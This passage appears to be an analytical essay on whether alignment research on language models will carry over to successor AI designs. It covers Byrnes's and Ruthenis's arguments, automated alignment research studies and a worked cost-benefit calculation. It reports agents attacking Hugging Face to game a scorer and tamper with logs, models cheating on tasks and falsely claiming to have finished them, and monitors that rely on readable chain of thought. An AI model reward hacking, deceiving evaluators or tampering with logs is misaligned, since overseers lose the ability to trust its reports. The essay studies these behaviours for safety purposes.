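The designers fix the costs I, which measure things such as physical damage. The system learns the costs T, which predict future values of I. The weights u and v set how much each cost counts, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Some of the fixed costs would serve as guardrails, such as a very large cost for swinging a knife near a person. LeCun contrasts this with language models, whose safety training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

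With this design, developers could add a guardrail without retraining the whole system and look up which cost term made it reject a plan. Both are hard with a language model because its norms are spread across billions of weights.

The hard part is calculating the costs. The robot arm's objective in V-JEPA 2-AC was a photograph, so it didn't cover anything outside the picture. A guardrail to protect people would need a detector that recognizes a person, and danger to that person, in a learned representation. Some of the details that a JEPA leaves out of its representation may matter for safety. As with AlphaEvolve, the search would also favour any harmful plan that the detector missed.

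Byrnes also points out that learned costs and values can apply to ideas that the fixed ones have never evaluated. A sensor can register damage after it happens, but it can't evaluate a plan to rewrite the system's own costs. If the learned part rates that plan highly, the fixed part responds only after the rewrite. In the title of a separate critique, Byrnes writes that LeCun's proposal "has an unsolved technical alignment problem".

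Explicit objectives therefore make it easier to see and change what a system is pursuing, but they are no easier to get right. A language model, by contrast, has learned a very broad set of norms, but nobody can say exactly what they are or when it will fail to follow them.

### Is there anything to learn from current models?

Thane Ruthenis thinks that good behaviour in language models is almost irrelevant to AGI, whichever design comes next. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, from December 2023, he says the traditional fears are about systems that can plot to change the world, as people can, and hide what they are doing. In his view, the reassuring evidence came from systems that couldn't do this. He compares using that evidence to studying gorilla brains to win an argument with a human about moral philosophy.

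Ruthenis considered language models safe even at 1,000 times their size, as long as developers kept the training setup of the time. He also thought the limitation that made them safe would keep them from inventing whole new fields of science, so any change that let them do so would also make them dangerous. He worried that developers wouldn't notice such a change. They might add a small improvement, keep thinking of the system as just a language model, and rely on safety findings that no longer applied.

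In the comments, one reader objected that language-model agents might automate human research but be unable to plot silently, because they would have to plan in readable text. The reader gave this about a 15% chance, and another thought it much more likely. GPT-6 Astra's improvement at unwritten reasoning has since made the idea less comforting. The first reader also thought that experiments on deliberately flawed models could produce significant evidence about AGI. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate, but he mostly stood by it.

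His warning about extrapolation is sound, but it applies much more to evidence that language models behave well than to evidence that they misbehave. A language model may behave well because it copies people, and a system that doesn't copy people would lack that reason. But if a flawed reward can teach even a language model to cheat, it can very likely teach an agent with no human norms to cheat as well.

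### Language models are moving in the same direction

RL on tasks with checkable answers now accounts for much of language models' recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, according to Transformer. Eight doublings of a behavior's probability are enough to change a model's character, even though Byrnes's invented figures make this RL look like a small addition to pretraining. Eight doublings multiply the probability by about 300, so a way of cheating that a model would have tried once in 400 attempts could be used three times in four.

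*Foom & Doom 2* describes the risk with pie charts. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is reliably nice, 2% is nice only until the model can gain by cheating, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the rude or incoherent behaviour, but the raters can't tell the other two kinds apart, so their shares grow to about 97% and 3%. If RL on results then multiplies the odds of the cheating kind by ten, its share rises to 25%.

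| Stage | Reliably nice | Nice until cheating pays | Rude or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| After training on human ratings | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| After RL on results | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Byrnes thinks RL makes models more competent but less trustworthy. Developers can reduce the loss of trustworthiness by fixing tasks that reward cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. They could also limit this kind of RL, or follow it with more training on experts' judgements. He says language models trained by roughly today's methods might or might not become badly misaligned, but he is much more pessimistic about brain-like AGI.

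#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what a language model can do in pursuit of a score. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. Of about 1,200 agents, 700 took part in the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

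Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Their behavior looks a lot like that of the boat-racing agent in the lagoon, but that agent had no concept of a race. Hundreds of these agents joined in even though they had learned from human text, which is full of explanations of why people shouldn't break into other people's computers.

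At least one agent refused to participate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the agent's reasoning, which called another agent's actions malicious. So the norms in human text still had some influence, but too little to stop the group. The other agents that stayed out may not have refused, since some may never have had the chance to join.

The incident shows that pretraining on human text doesn't reliably prevent ruthless pursuit of a score, but we don't yet know how much of the ruthlessness came from RL. The agents were taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to their assignment, and they could have learned the habits of hackers from text. After the incident, METR called for deeper investigations, including into whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,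 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

One of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack is also a problem for Ruthenis, because the agents planned over several days and tried to deceive the scorer. That is much closer to the plotting he feared than he expected language models to come. He could reply that the agents planned in written messages, or that companies have changed the training setup he was describing. But if language models can plan and deceive like this, they are now a useful source of evidence about goal-directed AI.

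### Architecture or training signal?

The training signal seems to matter more than the architecture. Replacing attention with Mamba changed surprisingly little about what a language model learned. In the taxi experiment, whether the same kind of transformer could recover from a detour depended on the routes it was trained on. Byrnes's argument is also more about training than architecture. He expects a language model to become ruthless too if its developers find a way to take it far beyond human data, because they would have to select its new ideas by how well those ideas worked.

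Architecture still matters because it affects which signals developers can use. A pretrained transformer can turn predictions of human text directly into behaviour, but a system with a separate world model and value function can learn what people know about kindness without valuing it.

An experiment could test the two factors separately. Researchers could train agents to clean a simulated house and reward them for how tidy it looks to a camera that sees only half of each room. Pushing rubbish out of view would then earn as much as throwing it away. They would need four kinds of agent:

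| Design | Copies human cleaners, then RL | RL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that chooses actions directly | A | B |
| Recurrent network with a world model and planner | C | D |

The researchers would compare the agents once they earned equal rewards, since a clumsy agent might fail to cheat only because it hadn't discovered how. If A and C usually threw the rubbish away while B and D hid it, the training signal would be responsible. If A and B behaved differently from C and D, the architecture would be responsible. In another version of C, the human recordings would train only the world model, not the agent's actions. Byrnes would expect this version to hide rubbish as often as D, even though it could predict exactly what a human cleaner would do.

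The researchers should then keep training A and C with the flawed reward. If A and C hid rubbish more and more often until they matched B and D, copying people would only have delayed the problem. If A and C levelled off well below B and D, the benefit of copying people would have lasted through at least this much training on the flawed reward, and the researchers could repeat the test with agents capable of noticing where the camera was pointing.

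## Is aligning current language models worth doing if they may be replaced?

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus on AI built with techniques they already knew. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could do what people do without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Most alignment research on language models is prosaic in this sense.

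Christiano thought there was a more than 10% chance that known techniques would be enough to build AGI. If they weren't, he still expected the eventual AGI to use many of them and to share some of their problems. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because far more people would have worked on the problem by then. An early AGI is also more likely to be built with known techniques, because researchers will have less time to invent new ones.

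Some people preferred to wait until they knew what AGI would look like. Christiano replied that there was a limit to how much effort waiting could save, even if every design needed completely different alignment research. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, a researcher who bets on it now has a 75% chance of wasting the work, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most four times as efficient. More generally, if the most likely design has probability P, the limit is 1/P.

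He added that even failure would be informative, because strong evidence that nobody can align prosaic AGI would give people a reason to coordinate on building something else.

### How the argument has held up

The 10% estimate now looks low. Demis Hassabis thinks existing techniques, with incremental improvements, have about a 50% chance of reaching AGI. But Christiano thought prosaic AGI would most likely come from RL, and the strongest general systems of the following years learned mainly by predicting text, so someone who took his advice in 2016 would have started on a rather different kind of system.

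His own work suggests that this mattered less than one might expect. He helped develop the 2017 method that used people's preferences to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In the middle of that year, a colleague tried it on an LSTM language model, but the results were too weak to justify a larger version. By 2019, a team at OpenAI had it working on newer language models, and it later helped turn text predictors into chatbots. So at least one alignment method has already worked across a change in both architecture and training data.

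This is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. Christiano himself says much of the older alignment research would have been needed only if learning from human preferences had required an impractical amount of data.

In 2016, Christiano wanted researchers to plan for AGI arriving within fifteen years. That is now a common forecast, and Hassabis expects AGI around 2030. But nothing since 2016 has tested Christiano's factor of ten. He based it on diminishing returns, which now partly weaken the case for research on language models because many more people do it.

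### Using language models to make their successor safe

Some findings about language models may apply directly to a different kind of system. Even if none do, the research could be useful through indirect transfer, meaning that if language models do much of the work of building their successor, their own alignment will affect how safe it is.

A well-aligned model could run safety experiments, search its successor's training data for problems and criticize the developers' plans. A badly misaligned one could sabotage the same work, or steer the successor toward its own goals. Even a model without hidden goals could do damage by wrongly claiming to have solved a safety problem when nobody can easily check. People could also use language models they trust to help oversee the successor while it runs.

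Jan Leike of Anthropic suggests in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people won't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it even more than they trust themselves. Because the model would be at about human level, researchers could still read and understand its work.

Language models were already useful to Leike's colleagues when he wrote this in January. Claude wrote almost all of their research code, and in an informal poll Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. But Leike's colleagues were studying language models, using methods that Claude could learn from years of published papers.

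### Can AI do alignment research?

Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) whether models that help develop their successors could similarly help alignment researchers. Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy and other failures with little human help.

The August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went much further, covering ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, hallucination and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

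Four other agents first surveyed the published research. The five researchers then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules prohibited training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

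The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 60% to 90% would have closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, while the ordinary average is 50%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

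For each of the ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to develop ideas for the same benchmarks. Each had up to eight hours, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

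According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because the human figure is an average for six people's ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary.

People also had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The results on unseen benchmarks are more convincing than the contest with people, because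 the agents couldn't use scores on those benchmarks to choose their best method.

#### From one model to the next

One part of the study comes closer to indirect transfer. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

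However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet chose its winner with the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive RL on other tasks. This gap is important because RL on results is one of the main suspected reasons language models learn to cheat.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are closely related, so their success is weak evidence about a successor that learned from video or from its own actions. Of the methods the agents proposed, 74% used the target model's own written answers as training material, so they need a target that can write. The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of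 the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They made this comparison only once, but it suggests that the agents may do worse on a new kind of system, which would have hardly any literature to review.

A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on reading the agents' chain of thought, so it might miss more cheating if future models write down less of their reasoning. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is worrying for a method that uses teams.

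### Mistakes that nobody catches

Chen and colleagues studied failures that researchers could already measure. Deciding whether a new kind of system is safe enough to release is much harder. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated researchers could get this decision badly wrong even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are most concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge wrongly. One example is deciding what clean test results imply about real-world behaviour. Training an agent on human approval doesn't fix this, because it leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which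 could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

Combining the evidence can also introduce error. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. The chance that all five clear it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if their mistakes would all come from the same false assumption. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their studies are probably closer to the second case than studies by separate human groups would be. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* raises the same problem and says science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes.

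Leike suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose lucky results, but not an assumption that every replication shares. He also thinks researchers can make progress measurable in many areas of alignment, and they have done so in several. But he admits that his team made little progress on hard-to-judge tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

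Current models are not reliable enough for this role. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The false claims were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. With a successor, people would know much less about which claims to doubt.

This is a serious objection to relying on language models to align a successor. It is also a reason to keep working on them, because a model that flagged when its evidence was weak would be far more useful for this job than one that only passed today's benchmarks.

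### Would aligned models speed up their successor?

A language model that does what its developers want is also more useful to people building its successor. Training on human preferences may already have sped up AI development in a similar way. One critic of Christiano estimated that ChatGPT, which relied on that method, had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Nobody can check either estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

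Whether a model helps safety research keep up depends on how much it speeds up that research and how much it speeds up building a successor. Suppose a company needs 10 months to build a successor and 12 months to learn how to align it, so the safety research will be 2 months late. A model that doubles the speed of both reduces the delay to 1 month. If it doubles the speed of building but makes safety research only 1.2 times as fast, the successor will be ready after 5 months and the safety research after 10, so the delay grows to 5 months. Chen and colleagues worry about the second case because the failures of advanced agents may appear only in experiments that last for days, whereas feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

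Alignment probably helps safety research more than it helps capabilities research, though. A developer can usually measure whether a change makes a model more capable, so even an untrustworthy assistant can be useful there. More results in safety research are hard to check, so it depends more on the assistant's honesty. Companies will use capable models to build new ones whether or not those models are aligned.

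An obedient model could still help a reckless company build something dangerous. Even a perfectly aligned language model that qualified as AGI would only postpone the problem if its users then built a successor that nobody could control. So indirect transfer also requires people to use these models for safety, and to stop if the models advise it.

### Byrnes and the "lesser problem"

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will invent their successor, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he says he isn't sure he would care if they did. He considers the period before the successor arrives "a lesser problem" that most alignment researchers already work on. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect a continuous path from language models to superintelligence. He adds that some of them say they are open to a change of paradigm but answer every other question as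 if they expected none.

The 95% is a guess about what people expect, which may differ from what they work on. A researcher who expects language models to become superintelligent may still do work that would apply to other kinds of AI. But the imbalance in effort is surely large, and an extra person can usually achieve more on a neglected problem.

Byrnes also thinks people have to do this work far in advance. Researchers who plan to switch when the successor appears may have almost no time left if it leads to superintelligence as quickly as he expects, or if companies find it within months of a stall in scaling, as *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts.

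Yet people will invent the successor in a world full of language models. For this reason, Byrnes is glad when others make that world wiser and safer, though he works on something else himself. Which of the two kinds of research an alignment researcher should choose depends on what else they could do with their time.

### How much is an hour worth?

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that AGI is a language model. If it isn't, let τ be the share of today's language-model work that still helps, directly or indirectly. Someone could instead pick one possible successor and study how to align it. Let q be the chance of picking the right one, if a successor does arrive. An hour on each kind of work then scores

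language models: p + (1 − p)·τ

one chosen successor: (1 − p)·q.

With p = 0.5 and τ = q = 0.3, an hour on language models scores 0.65 and an hour on a successor scores 0.15. Successor work would match language model work if an hour of it achieved about 4.3 times as much (0.65/0.15) when the guess is right. These numbers are illustrative, and different ones can reverse the ranking.

| Assumptions | p | τ | q | Language-model work | Successor work | Break-even factor |
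|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 4.3 |
| Language models very likely | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 14 |
| Nothing transfers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Language models unlikely | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Unlikely, with little transfer and a good guess | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Closer to Byrnes's view | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.4 |

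If an hour of each achieves the same amount, successor work comes out ahead only when

q − τ > p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, the right side is 1, so no values of q and τ can satisfy the condition. With p = 0.2, the right side is 0.25, so someone who is 50% sure of the successor's design and expects only 10% of language-model work to transfer should study the successor. Byrnes has a specific design in mind and doesn't expect language models to reach AGI, so his choice of research follows from his beliefs.

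The capabilities objection corresponds to a negative τ in the same formula, so that aligning language models does harm if a successor arrives. With the other starting values unchanged, successor work would be the better choice only if τ were below −0.7, meaning that language-model research would do more than 70% as much harm if a successor arrives as it would do good if none does.

#### What the calculation leaves out

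The formula undervalues successor work because it counts work based on a wrong guess as worthless. Research on a brain-like AGI might teach something useful about other systems, including language models. If 30% of the work still helps when the guess is wrong, its score rises from 0.15 to about 0.41, and the break-even factor falls to 1.6.

A successor might also be more dangerous than a language model, in which case an hour of useful work on it would prevent more harm. If such an hour counts w times as much, successor work is better when w·(q − τ) is more than p/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, w must be above 5. If τ is as large as q, language-model work is better however dangerous the successor is, because it helps with the successor just as much as successor work does. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* gives an example that ranks making the successor safe above both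 kinds of work on language models. That ranking in effect sets q to 1, though the post concedes that the problem might be too hard for any effort to matter.

Byrnes's 95% could make an even larger difference. Suppose it is the share of alignment researchers' hours that goes to language models, which then get 19 times as many hours as everything else. If each doubling of the hours adds the same amount of progress, the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. An hour on the neglected side then achieves 19 times as much as an hour on language models, far more than the 4.3 times needed to break even. If progress instead grows with the square root of the hours, the factor is √19, or about 4.4, and the two options are almost equal. If language models take up only 80% of the hours, the factor is at most 4, and language-model work stays at least slightly ahead.

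So even someone who thinks most of the field should work on language models could reasonably want the next researcher to work on a successor. Nobody knows how quickly returns diminish in alignment research, or how much of the remaining 5% goes to designs that could plausibly work.

Researchers can also switch to working on the successor later. Once its design is clear, they no longer have to guess, so an hour of work on it is worth 1/q times as much as before. With q = 0.3, waiting is better than guessing if more than 30% of the available time remains when the design becomes clear, even for someone who does nothing useful until then. A researcher who aligns language models in the meantime could justify waiting with less time left. On Byrnes's timetable, however, hardly any time would remain after that point.

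### Research that doesn't depend on the architecture

Some safety work does not depend on which architecture AGI uses. AI control is the study of how to get useful work from a system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much of it assumes only that AI is a computer program whose access to files and networks people can restrict. Better computer security and theoretical research on how goal-directed agents behave are similarly general.

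If an hour of general work is useful in every future but achieves only a share g of what a specialized hour achieves when relevant, it scores g. In the starting case, g has to exceed 0.65 for general work to beat work on language models, which is a high bar for research that can't use the details of any real system. If p is only 0.2, with the same τ and q, the threshold falls to 0.44. General work is therefore most attractive to people who doubt that language models will become AGI but have no idea what will.

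Some of this work would be less useful if another kind of AI replaced language models. A government that tracks large data centres can monitor anyone who trains a leading language model. But in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence would need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once they knew how. Tracking data centres would then help only slightly. He also thinks public campaigns against language models can backfire, because researchers trying to replace them can agree with the criticism and present their own systems as the safer choice.
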